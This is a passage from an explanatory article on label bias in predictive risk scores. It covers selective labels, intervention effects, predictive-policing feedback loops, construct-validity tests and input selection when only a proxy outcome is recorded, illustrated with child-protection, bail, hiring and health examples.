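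Another method, latent class analysis, estimates the error in each of several imperfect records from how often they agree. It assumes that, among people with the same true outcome, errors in one record are unrelated to errors in the others. Arrests and convictions would violate this assumption, because an offence that police never discover is missing from both. If none of these methods is possible, a team can assume errors of different sizes and check whether its conclusions change, including conclusions about which group suffers more errors. This can show how wrong the record would have to be to change a decision, though it does not correct the record.

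### When help changes the outcome

The second source, *intervention effects*, comes from an arrow that runs from the decision to the outcome. Suppose a child-protection hotline receives calls about 100 children, each with a 50% risk of serious harm in the coming year. Caseworkers help all of them, which lowers the risk to 20%, and the record later shows that 20 children came to harm. A model trained on that record would predict a 20% risk for similar children, even though their risk without help is 50%.

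The 20% figure correctly describes what happened. But a caseworker will use it to decide whether the next child needs help, and may leave the family alone because 20% looks low, even though that child's risk without help is 50%. The error grows as the help becomes more effective, so the model will most underestimate the risk for the children who would benefit most from help.

An ordinary model estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome for people with inputs X under whatever decisions staff made in the past. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) propose predicting *counterfactual risk* instead, which is the chance of the outcome under a specified decision, usually the decision not to intervene. For that decision, the model estimates E[Y⁰ | X], where Y⁰ is the outcome without intervention.

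Nobody can observe Y⁰ for a child who received help. A model can still learn it from the cases that staff left alone, provided that three assumptions hold:

- Intervening in one case does not change the outcome of another.
- The data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.
- Every kind of case had some chance of receiving no intervention.

The third assumption fails for the 100 children above because all of them received help, so their records cannot show that 50% would have come to harm without it. If caseworkers had left 20 of them without help for reasons unrelated to risk, about 10 of those 20 would have come to harm, and the records would have shown the true rate. The second assumption is harder to deal with because no test on the data can confirm it.

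The researchers tried the method on more than 30,000 calls to the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They predicted whether someone would call about the same child again within six months. Earlier work had predicted removal from home, but removals are recorded only after an investigation, so they cannot show what happens without one.

The ordinary model looked better when tested against the recorded outcomes. The researchers then estimated what would have happened if nobody had investigated any of the calls. They used a *doubly robust* method, which starts with a predicted outcome for every call and adjusts it using the prediction errors on calls that staff did not investigate. Uninvestigated calls get more weight if they are of a type that staff usually investigated. If staff left one in four calls of some type uninvestigated, each of those counts four times. The estimate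 is sound if either the predictions or the weights are right. The counterfactual model was better when judged by this estimate.

Since both tests rest partly on assumptions, the team also looked at what caseworkers did later. If the hotline investigated half of all calls, roughly its actual rate, the ordinary model would have screened out nearly 50% of the cases in which caseworkers eventually removed the child. The counterfactual model would have screened out 27%. The ordinary model scored 0.48 for how accurately it ranked cases by risk of removal, and the counterfactual model scored 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. The difference is clear, but 0.62 is not a strong score, and removal reflects caseworkers' judgement rather than a direct measurement of danger.

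An intervention can also make an accurate model look unfair. In an example from Coston and colleagues, a school offers tutoring at the same time as girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who attends passes the exam. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without tutoring will flag some boys who then pass. When its predictions are checked against exam results, the model has a higher false positive rate for boys than for girls.

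### People whose outcome nobody saw

With *selective labels*, the decision determines whether an outcome is recorded. Suppose 100 defendants look alike on file. A judge releases 50 of them, and police rearrest 10, or 20%. If the judge had released the other 50, police would have rearrested 20 of them, or 40%. The rearrest rate for the whole group would then have been 30%, but a model can be trained only on outcomes for the 50 who were released, whose rate was 20%.

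The same gap appears wherever an organisation learns the outcome for only some of the people it judges. A lender doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a welfare office may confirm fraud only in the files it investigates. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a medical example, in which a diagnosis exists only for patients who had the test.

The harm from missing outcomes depends on how the judge chose whom to release. If the judge had tossed a coin for each defendant, the missing outcomes would have done little harm, because both halves would have had a rearrest rate of about 30% and a model could have learned that rate from the 50 who went home.

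*Selection bias* arises when facts about people influenced past decisions (an arrow from X or Z to D), so that those with recorded outcomes differ from those without. A judge who detains people with many previous arrests leaves mostly low-risk people in the data. If those arrests are on file, an analyst can compensate by giving more weight to the few high-risk people the judge released. If judges release one in five defendants of some type, each released defendant of that type counts five times. This works only if every type of defendant had some chance of release and no unrecorded fact affected both release and the outcome.

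*Confounding* occurs when something missing from the file affects both the decision and the likely outcome (arrows from Z to both D and Y). The judge may have heard a defendant threaten a witness, for instance, but the database doesn't record it. In the example, all 100 defendants look alike on file, so the difference between 20% and 40% has to come from facts of this kind. Weighting cannot remove confounding, and a data scientist who has only the file cannot detect it.

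Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, tested how much depends on such assumptions. They trained models on 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Defendants denied bail were in jail, so only 0.01% of them failed to appear. Defendants who had not paid their bail in full appeared 99.3% of the time, mostly for the same reason. The researchers treated the records of detained people in five ways.

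| Treatment of detained defendants | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Keep the record that they appeared | They would also have appeared if released |
| Mark them all as failing to appear | None would have appeared if released |
| Leave them out | They are a random sample of all defendants |
| Leave them out and weight the others | The file holds everything that influenced release, and everyone had some chance of it |
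| Copy the outcomes of similar released defendants | The file shows who is truly similar |

How missing outcomes were treated changed the predictions more than which of three types of model was used. Weighting made almost no difference compared with leaving detained people out. A test set can't show which treatment is best, because it is missing the same outcomes as the training set.

Steging and Zbiegień suggest using the first two treatments as lower and upper limits. For the 100 defendants above, the equivalent limits are a 10% rearrest rate, if police would have rearrested none of the detained people, and 60%, if they would have rearrested all of them. The true rate must fall within that range, but the range is too wide to guide many decisions.

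Comparing judges who differ in leniency can narrow the range of possible rearrest rates. If a more lenient judge hears 100 cases of the same kind and releases 90 of the defendants, and police rearrest 25 of them, only 10 outcomes are missing. The rearrest rate if everyone were released must then lie between 25% and 35%. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) develops bounds on the misconduct rate that would result if New York City courts released every defendant. Comparing judges can work even when they rely on facts outside the file, as long as the court assigns cases without regard to risk and a judge affects rearrest only by releasing or detaining people. The second assumption can easily fail because, as Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, judges can also release people under supervision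 or other conditions, which may change what a defendant does.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which is sceptical of tools that predict rare violence, accepts that released defendants are probably less dangerous than detained ones. But it uses this point against the tools' supporters, arguing that if detained people are far more dangerous, judges are already good at recognising danger without a score. It adds that if a tool can't beat judges on the people they release, whose outcomes can be checked, there is little reason to trust it on those they detain. This is a good argument against a tool that has failed such a comparison, but it doesn't show that every tool would fail.

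Intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding all depend on the decision affecting the outcome or how it is recorded. Guerdan and colleagues contrast bail with an experiment in which people estimated the number of jelly beans in an image with a model's help. A guess neither changes the number of beans nor hides it, so someone who notices a detail the model lacks only gains a chance to improve on its estimate. In a bail hearing, such private knowledge also influences who goes home, and so whose outcomes are available to train the next model. Unevenly gathered data, such as a survey of volunteers, can mislead in any task, but the decision doesn't cause that problem. Measurement error can also occur when the decision has no effect on the outcome or its recording, since a careless count of the beans would be wrong whatever anyone guessed.

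### Records that a score helps to create

A score that guides decisions also shapes the data used to train the next one. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but police have patrolled A more heavily for years and have recorded 60 crimes there and 40 in B. Each day the department sends its only officer to a district chosen at random in proportion to these records, so A gets 60% of the visits. The officer is equally likely to find a crime in either district and adds each one found to the records. About 60% of the new records will then come from A, and the department may take this as confirmation that A has more crime.

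*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as draws from an urn. Red and black balls represent recorded crimes in the two districts, and each discovery adds another ball of the colour just drawn. When the districts have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends on the starting numbers. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, the share will most likely settle between 50% and 70%, and collecting more data will not correct it to one half.

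Small real differences make things worse. Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of records, and λ_A and λ_B the chances of finding a crime on a visit. The probability that the next record comes from A is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

If districts A and B start with equal records, but a patrol visit has a 10% chance of producing a record in A and an 11% chance in B, about 52% of new records come from B. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would also send about 52% of them to B. But B's extra records bring it extra visits, which produce still more records, and in the long run B gets every patrol.

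Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop because they enter the data regardless of where police are sent. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas, where the area with more estimated drug use should have received 56.7% of police. When the model used only crimes that officers discovered, it eventually sent all police there. When it gave reported crimes equal weight, the split was closer to correct but still wrong.

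Lum and Isaac ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, on Oakland's police records of drug crimes. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. They then assumed police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. Under that assumption, its predictions became increasingly concentrated on the areas it had already targeted.

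Both studies simulated what such software would do rather than observing a police force using it. Feedback does not always make bias worse. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used crime data from Baltimore and found that racial bias grew in most scenarios, but not in those where changes in recorded crime shifted police attention to other neighbourhoods.

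Loops of this kind also affect decisions about individuals. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* gives a simple mathematical example in which a model accepts only people with a certain trait, and all of them turn out well. Retraining only on the accepted people pushes the weight on that trait to its maximum. The rejected people might have done just as well without the trait, but their outcomes never enter the data.

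Ensign and colleagues propose breaking the policing loop by discarding a larger share of the records of discovered crimes from places that police visit more often. If officers spend 90% of their time in district A and 10% in district B, the department keeps 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B. If the districts have equal crime, they then contribute equally to the data (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9). In the simulations, this brought the predictions close to the correct division.

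The correction assumes that officers discover crime, and residents report it, at the rate it occurs. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. Discarding records can adjust for how often officers visited a district but not for what they ignored there. Sending the officer to a random district each day would stop the predictions from affecting the records used to make later ones, but the department would no longer be using the predictions to assign patrols. It could instead make a small share of patrols random and use their records to check those from the other patrols. But if officers overlook more crime in one district than another, the records from the random patrols will be skewed in the same way.

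## Testing whether a score predicts what it should

Developers usually test a model by holding back some of their data during training and then checking the model's predictions on those cases. This catches a model that has only memorised its training data. But the held-back cases are labelled with the same proxy outcome, so the test cannot show whether that outcome was the right thing to predict.

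Guerdan and colleagues separate two steps that developers tend to treat as one. In the measurement step, someone chooses a record to stand for the intended outcome. In the prediction step, a model learns to predict that record. Held-out data test only the prediction step. Suppose a yes/no record is wrong for 20% of people and a model disagrees with the record for 10%, so the held-out test gives an error rate of 10%. The model's error rate on the intended outcome could be anywhere from 10%, if every disagreement corrects a mistake in the record, to 30%, if none does.

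Even a score's predictive accuracy is easy to test badly. In August 2016, the hotline in Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each child from 1 to 20 for the chance that, if the county investigates, it will remove the child from home within two years. In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) admit to two mistakes in the original evaluation. Siblings from the same call could appear in both the training and the test data, and the team had chosen the model's inputs using all the data. Both mistakes made the tool look more accurate than it was. With a corrected test, a copy of the original model had a ranking accuracy of 0.74, and the best replacement had 0.80.

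### Imagining a perfect prediction

The easiest check on a proxy, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the *oracle test*, requires no data. The evaluator imagines an oracle that knows with certainty who will have the recorded outcome, then lists the concerns about the system that would remain. A more accurate model cannot fix these concerns, because the oracle already predicts the outcome perfectly.

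The tool's developers applied this thought experiment to their own tool, imagining an oracle that predicts without error which children the county will remove. Even then, removal might match severe maltreatment more closely for some racial groups than for others, because groups differ in how often people report them and how often the county investigates. Staff would still have to consider factors other than removal, such as which services a family could use. The predictions would not show why a child was going to be removed or whether help could prevent it.

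The developers had good reasons for choosing removal. The county records it directly, and the staff who screen calls do not decide it, so they cannot easily make the score come true. The tool originally had a second score, for the chance that someone would call about the child again if the county did not investigate, but it never came into wide use. After reviewing the scores given to actual cases, the county concluded that the risk of another call was a poor guide to whether a call deserved investigation, since people call again for many reasons that don't require protective services. An oracle test might have exposed this problem before anyone built the model. The same problem counts against the counterfactual model that Coston and colleagues trained on the county's calls, which also predicted new calls.

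The oracle test finds only the problems that the people doing it think of. A parent or a caseworker may think of one that would not occur to a data scientist. The test is also a thought experiment, so it cannot measure how large a problem is.

### Questions for a hiring score

Social scientists have more systematic ways to question a measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought them together for people who build computer systems. *Reliability* means that similar inputs give similar results. The paper divides construct validity into seven aspects.

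Suppose a company wants to hire call-centre staff who will be good at solving customers' problems. It trains a model on supervisors' ratings of past recruits and uses it to give each applicant a score from 0 to 100.

| Aspect | Question about the hiring score | A worrying finding |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does someone who reapplies a month later, with the same skills, get a similar score? | 35 in May and 80 in June |
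| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible to people who know the job? | The most respected staff would score near the bottom |
| Content validity | Do the ratings cover all of what the company means by a good recruit, and nothing else? | Supervisors rate speed and never learn whether the problem was solved |
| Convergent validity | Does the score agree with other measures of the same ability that have already held up? | It is unrelated to performance in a careful work trial |
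| Discriminant validity | Does the score follow something it should not? | It tracks applicants' accents more closely than their skill |
| Predictive validity | Does the score predict related facts that played no part in building it? | Customers of high scorers call back about the same problem just as often |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores fit what is already known about the ability? | Experience improves performance in every other study but has no link with the score |
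| Consequential validity | What happens once the company uses the score? | Applicants learn which phrases raise it |

Reliability is a sensible first check because it often takes only a second measurement. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose effectiveness score, based on his students' test results, was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Their other example is Universal Credit, a British benefits system that added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The developers could have found this fault before it hurt anyone by moving the start of the window a few days and comparing the results. But a reliable score can still be wrong, since a supervisor who dislikes quiet people may rate them low every year.

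Convergent validity is the easiest of the seven to misuse. The company might be reassured that its score agrees closely with a rival product's, although the rival also trained its model on supervisors' ratings. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing a score with a poorly validated measure creates a false sense of security, and give the example of two crime scores that both rely on arrests. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar doubt about language models used as judges, because researchers check them against human ratings of uncertain quality.

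Unlike a held-out test, a test of predictive validity requires a fact from outside the model. The score would have to predict whether customers call back, for example, rather than next year's supervisor ratings.

None of these questions has a pass mark. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree that people have to argue for with evidence. That makes validity harder to write into a contract than an accuracy figure, and it lets a vendor answer only the easy questions. A buyer could reasonably ask for all eight answers in writing.

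### Checking the score against other outcomes

*Outcome cross-validation* addresses some of these questions with a calculation. The team trains a model on one proxy, then measures how well its scores predict several others that experts also consider reasonable. The comparison of cost and illness in health care was partly a check of this kind. If the scores predict only the original proxy well, the model has probably learned something peculiar to that proxy.

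The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* links the Allegheny tool's scores to records from Pittsburgh's children's hospital. Among children in the top 5% of scores, 2.0 in every 100 had a hospital visit for an abuse injury, compared with 0.2 in every 100 in the bottom half. The researchers also checked for a link with cancer, which a maltreatment score should not predict, and found none. Mathematica's *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk* likewise reports no relationship between a child-protection score in San Diego and medical visits unrelated to maltreatment.

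This is good evidence that a score trained on removals detects real danger and not just families who visit hospitals often. It is weaker evidence that the score works equally well for everyone, because the Pittsburgh study found it particularly sensitive to the risk facing White children. A team should therefore run these checks separately for each group. Hospital records also have gaps, since neglect may never cause an injury that a doctor treats.

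The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy digest human decisions and machine predictions* summarises a study of a model that predicted whether defendants would miss court. The 1% with the highest predicted risk missed court at 3.6 times the overall rate and were re-arrested at 2.4 times the overall rate, so the score helps predict both outcomes. But both are selective labels, recorded only for defendants who were released, so agreement between them doesn't show what detained defendants would have done.

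Staff judgement can also serve as a cross-check. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict which calls hotline workers would choose to investigate. They then picked out the calls where the prediction was nearly certain and did not depend on the past decisions of only one or two workers. Workers consistently treated some of these calls as high risk, but a model trained on removals did not score them as high risk. This difference makes sense if a family needs a visit but is unlikely to lose a child.

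De-Arteaga and colleagues then trained a model that used the workers' decision as the label where workers agreed and the removal record elsewhere. The model identified the overlooked cases more precisely, but this is an improvement only if the workers were right. Their agreement could reflect expertise or a shared prejudice, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell which from records of past decisions.

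Sometimes none of the candidate proxies is good enough to use. *proxymate* (2026) describes software that Meta has used to check stand-in measures for its products. In two applications the checks rejected every candidate, which stopped the company from using a personalisation model trained on biased outcomes. Public agencies rarely plan for this result, but a team isn't really testing its labels unless it accepts that none of them may be usable.

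### A statistical test for predicting the wrong thing

A score can predict several appropriate outcomes and still predict something unacceptable even better. Coston offers a formal four-step test for this. The analyst chooses one or more permissible proxies, Y₁ to Y_M, and an impermissible proxy, Ỹ, such as race. The score must predict every permissible proxy better than it predicts Ỹ. The test sets no maximum correlation with Ỹ because even a valid score may correlate with race, since historical inequality can make the intended outcome itself differ between racial groups.

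1. *Calibrate the score to each outcome.* A number built to predict grades is not on the right scale for predicting race. For each outcome y, a method called Platt scaling uses a separate set of people to fit two constants, A and B, so that a score s becomes a probability: P(y = 1 | s) = 1 / (1 + exp(A·s + B)).
2. *Calculate each person's loss*, a penalty for a bad prediction. With log loss, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what turned out to be true. If the model gives an outcome an 80% chance, the loss is 0.22 if it occurs and 1.61 if it does not.
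3. *Compare expected losses.* The score has discriminant validity if E[L(Ỹ)] > E[L(Yⱼ)] for every permissible proxy, where L(Y) is the loss for outcome Y. The null hypothesis, which the data have to overturn, is that the score predicts Ỹ at least as well as one of them.
4. *Check whether chance could explain the difference.* With one permissible proxy, the analyst subtracts one loss from the other for each person and applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which weighs positive against negative differences by their rank in size. With several, the analyst ranks each person's losses, averages the rank of Ỹ, and shuffles the losses within each person many times to see how often chance produces an average as high. Holm's correction sets stricter thresholds when the analyst tests several models or impermissible proxies.

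Coston first tried the test on law school records. A simple model used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year law grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, with a p-value near 0, and its ranking accuracy for gender was 0.50, no better than chance. It failed for race, recorded only as white or non-white, with a p-value near 1. Its ranking accuracy was 0.89 for race but 0.63 for first-year grades, the outcome it was trained to predict.

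Another model used *adversarial training*, which penalises a model if a second model can predict a person's race from what the first has learned. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.10 with race, compared with 0.39 for the simple model, and were more strongly correlated with every academic outcome than with race. The model failed Coston's test, though an analyst who looked only at correlations might have approved it.

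A failed test is inconclusive. The procedure limits the chance of a false pass to 5%, but it doesn't limit how often a valid score fails, which can easily happen with a small sample. Coston advises collecting more test data first and then, if the score still fails, reconsidering the choice of outcome. Adjusting the model until it passes would make the pass poor evidence that the score is valid.

A score can also fail because of how common each outcome is, and calibration only partly removes this problem. After calibration, a score that contained no information would give everyone the same probability, equal to the outcome's overall frequency. Its average log loss would be 0.69 for an outcome that half of people have, such as above-median grades, but only 0.25 for one that 93% have, such as being white in the law school data. A useless score would therefore appear to predict race much better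 than grades.

The effect appears when Coston uses high family income, which about 8% of applicants have, as the impermissible proxy. The model's ranking accuracy was 0.54 for income, barely above chance, and 0.65 for final grades. It still failed the test because 92% of applicants, about the share without high incomes, had a lower loss for income than for grades. The simple model's failure on race has better support, since ranking accuracy does not depend on how common an outcome is, and the model's 0.89 for race is far higher than its accuracy for any academic outcome. The evidence against the adversarially trained model is weaker, because its ranking accuracy was 0.64 for race and between 0.60 and 0.65 for the academic outcomes. Measuring each loss against that of a useless score would make the comparison fairer.

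Coston's other trial used COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, with records from Broward County, Florida. The permissible proxy was re-arrest within two years, though Coston used it only to illustrate the method and does not recommend building models on it. The impermissible proxies were being under 25 and being Black. Age is a legitimate input here, but the test was meant to check whether the score does more than pick out young defendants, since earlier research had found that such predictions depend mostly on age and past offences.

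The test did not establish that the COMPAS score predicts what it should. For age, the p-value was near 1, and the score's ranking accuracy was almost the same for re-arrest (0.70) as for being under 25 (0.69). For race, the p-value of 0.0255 narrowly missed the threshold of 0.025. However, an appendix to the same paper lists a p-value near 0 and a pass for COMPAS and race, so the race result is best treated as unsettled.

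Even a clear pass would have left the main doubts about COMPAS in place. A pass rules out only one specific failure, and only for the impermissible proxy that the analyst named. If arrests are a poor record of crime, a score can predict arrests better than it predicts race and still predict crime poorly. The data also cover only defendants who had the opportunity to reoffend, while courts would use the score on all defendants.

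### When people disagree about the goal

All these tests require someone to say what the score ought to measure. Coston's test requires a list of permissible proxies, and content validity requires a definition of the goal. If a company's managers think a good recruit is one who sells more, and its customers think it is one who solves their problem, they can't settle the disagreement by calculation. Whoever controls the definition can also make almost any score valid. A company that defines a good recruit as "someone supervisors rate highly" has turned its proxy into its intended outcome, so the oracle test will reveal far fewer problems.

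Jacobs and Wallach accept that many goals are *essentially contested*, meaning that people understand them in different and sometimes conflicting ways. In some traditions of social science, a measure isn't valid until everyone agrees on one meaning. Jacobs and Wallach ask only that developers state which meaning they are using. Their rule is more practical, since courts and employers will keep making decisions while the meaning is disputed. It also lets more people join the argument. A job applicant who can't assess a loss function can still object to defining a good recruit as someone the supervisor likes.

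The tests are still useful when managers and customers disagree about the definition, because the company can run them once under each. A score that changes by 45 points in a month fails under both definitions, and so does one that correlates more strongly with accents than with sales or solved problems. If the score predicts sales well but solved problems badly, the tests don't settle the dispute, but the managers then have to defend choosing sales.

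## Choosing inputs when only a proxy is recorded

A team that knows its recorded outcome is flawed, but has no better one to train on, can still choose which inputs the model uses. When the record is a proxy, an extra input can improve predictions of the record while making the score a worse guide to the outcome people care about. The usual advice to include every available input, since training should use the helpful ones and ignore the rest, works when the model predicts that outcome directly.

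Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel prove this in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. They compare two scores, both of which predict the record Y. The shorter one, s(X) = E[Y | X], uses a set of inputs X. The longer one, s(X,Z) = E[Y | X, Z], also uses Z. Their theorem gives the difference between the two scores' average squared errors on the intended outcome Y*:

E[(s(X,Z) − Y*)²] − E[(s(X) − Y*)²] = E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)] − 2·E[Cov(s(X,Z), Y* | X)]

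A positive result means Z made the score worse. Var is the variance, a measure of spread. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The "| X" limits each comparison to people with the same values of X.

The first two terms on the right measure how much Z improves the prediction of the record, and this improvement adds to the longer score's error. Only the last term can offset it, and only if the longer score rises and falls with the intended outcome among people who are alike on X. If the record were perfect, the covariance would equal the improvement, and the error would fall by exactly that amount.

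The proof takes three steps:

1. Expand each squared error into E[s²] + E[Y*²] − 2E[s·Y*]. The middle term is the same for both scores and cancels.
2. Among people with the same X, the longer score averages out to the shorter one. The difference between the two E[s²] terms is therefore the variance that Z adds to the score, which equals the improvement in predicting the record.
3. For the same reason, the difference between the two E[s·Y*] terms is the average covariance between the longer score and Y* among people with the same X.

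A corollary covers the case in which Z is a single input and the longer score is a straight-line function of it. Leaving Z out reduces the error on the intended outcome if, among people alike on X, Z is unrelated to that outcome or is related to it and to the record in opposite directions. Leaving Z out can also reduce the error when both relations are in the same direction, because the theorem implies that Z then helps only if its covariance with the intended outcome is more than half as large as its covariance with the record.

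The usual advice to use every available input still holds when the error in the record is random and unrelated to any input. Suppose the recorded outcome is Y = Y* + S, where Y* is the intended outcome and S is this error. Then E[Y | X, Z] = E[Y* | X, Z] + E[S], so each score is the best available prediction of the intended outcome plus the same constant. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* shows that extra inputs cannot raise the expected error in this case. Random typing errors in hospital bills roughly meet this condition, but the errors in arrest records do not, because the amount of crime they miss depends on where the police go.

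### A worked example with arrests

The three researchers illustrate the theorem with a simple model of arrests. Z is the level of policing in a person's neighbourhood, B₀ and B₁ are past and future offending, and A₀ and A₁ are past and future arrests. Every variable has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so a value of 1 is moderately above average. The model has four parameters: α is the effect of policing on arrests, γ the effect of offending on arrests, δ the covariance between past and future offending that neighbourhood does not explain, and β the link between neighbourhood and offending. Set the first three to 0.4 and β to 0, so that people offend equally often wherever they live:

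A₀ = 0.4·Z + 0.4·B₀ + noise

A₁ = 0.4·Z + 0.4·B₁ + noise

The covariances follow by multiplying along the links between variables:

- Arrests, past or future, with neighbourhood: 0.4
- Past arrests with future arrests: 0.4² + 0.4² × 0.4 = 0.224
- Past arrests with future offending: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- Neighbourhood with future offending: 0

A regression that predicts future arrests from past arrests alone gives the score 0.224·A₀. Adding neighbourhood changes the score to 0.076·A₀ + 0.370·Z. The weight on past arrests is (0.224 − 0.4 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.076, and the weight on neighbourhood is (0.4 − 0.224 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.370.

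| Score | Mean squared error on arrest | Mean squared error on offending | Correlation with offending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average for everyone | 1.000 | 1.000 | none |
| Past arrests | 0.950 | 0.978 | 0.16 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.835 | 1.140 | 0.03 |

A developer who tests against arrests would readily choose the longer score, even though it forecasts offending worse than giving everybody the same number. Rescaling the score would not fix this, because the correlations show that its ranking of people is almost unrelated to how much they will offend.

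Suppose two people both have a past-arrest value of 1, but one lives in a heavily policed area (Z = 1) and the other in a lightly policed one (Z = −1).

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Score from past arrests | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Score from past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.45 | −0.29 |
| Expected future offending | 0.11 | 0.27 |

Where there are more police, fewer offences produce the same record. The person in the heavily policed area has therefore probably offended less, and will probably offend less in future, but is still more likely to be arrested again. The longer score correctly ranks that person higher for risk of arrest, but this ranking is the wrong way round for offending.

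Neighbourhood contains useful information about offending here. A regression on future offending would give it a weight of −0.076, whereas training on arrests gives it +0.370. If people in heavily policed areas really did offend more, the positive weight would become useful once β passed about 0.38, with the other values unchanged. That threshold is nearly the size of policing's direct effect on arrests.

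In practice nobody knows β. The researchers also used 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county, with real rearrests as the recorded proxy and simulated offending as the true outcome. When they assumed that people arrested in high-policing areas were less likely to offend than others with the same age and number of past arrests, a model with those two inputs ranked people by simulated offending better than a model that also had location. When they assumed that people arrested in those areas were sufficiently more likely to offend, the model with location did better. The evidence on unequal arrest makes the first assumption plausible for drug offences, but these simulations cannot establish it.

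### Fewer inputs for a health score

The same paper tests the idea on the synthetic health-cost data that Obermeyer's team released. Both of its models predicted future medical costs. One used all 150 available inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, which excluded past spending, age, sex and race. The researchers then counted how many of each model's highest-ranked patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

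The model with 128 inputs found more of these high-need patients at every programme size, and it also enrolled more Black patients. Past spending predicts future spending well partly because it reflects who can easily get to a doctor, so it is much like neighbourhood in the arrest example.

Because the data are synthetic, the result needs to be repeated on real records. The comparison also removed spending and demographic facts together, so it cannot show which of them caused the harm. Where a better label exists, switching to it is still the more direct fix. Where none does, the paper suggests that a team that can establish the true outcome for only a few people should use those cases to compare lists of inputs, even if there are too few to train a model.

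Inputs that reveal group membership deserve particular suspicion. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports experiments on seven datasets in which researchers removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, changed some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and varied how easily the inputs revealed membership. They kept the test data clean. Removing group members did less harm than conventional wisdom suggests, but biased labels combined with inputs that revealed membership could do far more.

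### Starting from what experts look for

Removing suspect inputs is hard when the data is text. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, from 4 to 20, as the truth, then created a biased record by raising men's scores and lowering women's. They used a common method to convert each application into about 1,000 numbers summarising its text, and trained a model to predict the biased scores from those numbers.

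These numbers predicted an applicant's gender almost perfectly, with a ranking accuracy of 0.996. When the researchers shifted scores by an average of 2.5 points in each direction, the share of women in the model's top fifth fell to almost zero. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender lowered the ranking accuracy to 0.81, so a model could still learn much of the bias.

The researchers then took the opposite approach, working with the admissions staff to list 396 things that matter in an application, such as coursework, work experience and what referees wrote. They had a language model rate every application on each. A model trained on these ratings admitted the classes with the best gender balance and the highest original scores. It predicted the biased record less accurately than the text-based model did, but predicted the officers' actual scores more accurately.

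The study's design favours this method, because the staff who produced the "true" scores also helped to write the list. The method also protects much less against bias that involves something on the list. When the researchers simulated officers who over-rewarded degrees in economics, business and engineering, the quality of the admitted class fell as the bias grew. Still, the method gives a team a reason to use each input besides how well it predicts a doubtful record.

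### Modelling the error instead

Dropping neighbourhood from the arrest score discards information that would have helped if the model had used it with the right sign. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) try to keep such information by modelling the intended outcome as a hidden quantity. One layer of their model describes how the inputs relate to the intended outcome, and another describes how the inputs and that outcome together produce the record. In a Bayesian model, the analyst states in advance which values of each unknown are plausible, and the data then narrow them down.

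On the simulated arrest data, this model beat both regressions at every value of β and performed almost as well as a model trained on offending itself. Its errors were unrelated to neighbourhood, whereas both regressions made systematic errors that depended on where people lived.

The analyst must supply assumptions about β and γ because arrest records reveal only the total link between neighbourhood and arrests, α + βγ. A total of 0.4 could mean that police make more arrests in some places, that people there offend more, or both, and more arrest data cannot separate these explanations. Mikhaeil and colleagues centred their assumptions on the values they had used to create the data. When they supplied wrong values, accuracy fell, and a wrong β brought back the systematic errors by neighbourhood. They accept that nobody can check these assumptions for real crime. They argue that an ordinary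 regression on arrests also depends on assumptions about crime but leaves them unstated, while their model lets an analyst vary the assumptions and see how much the predictions change.

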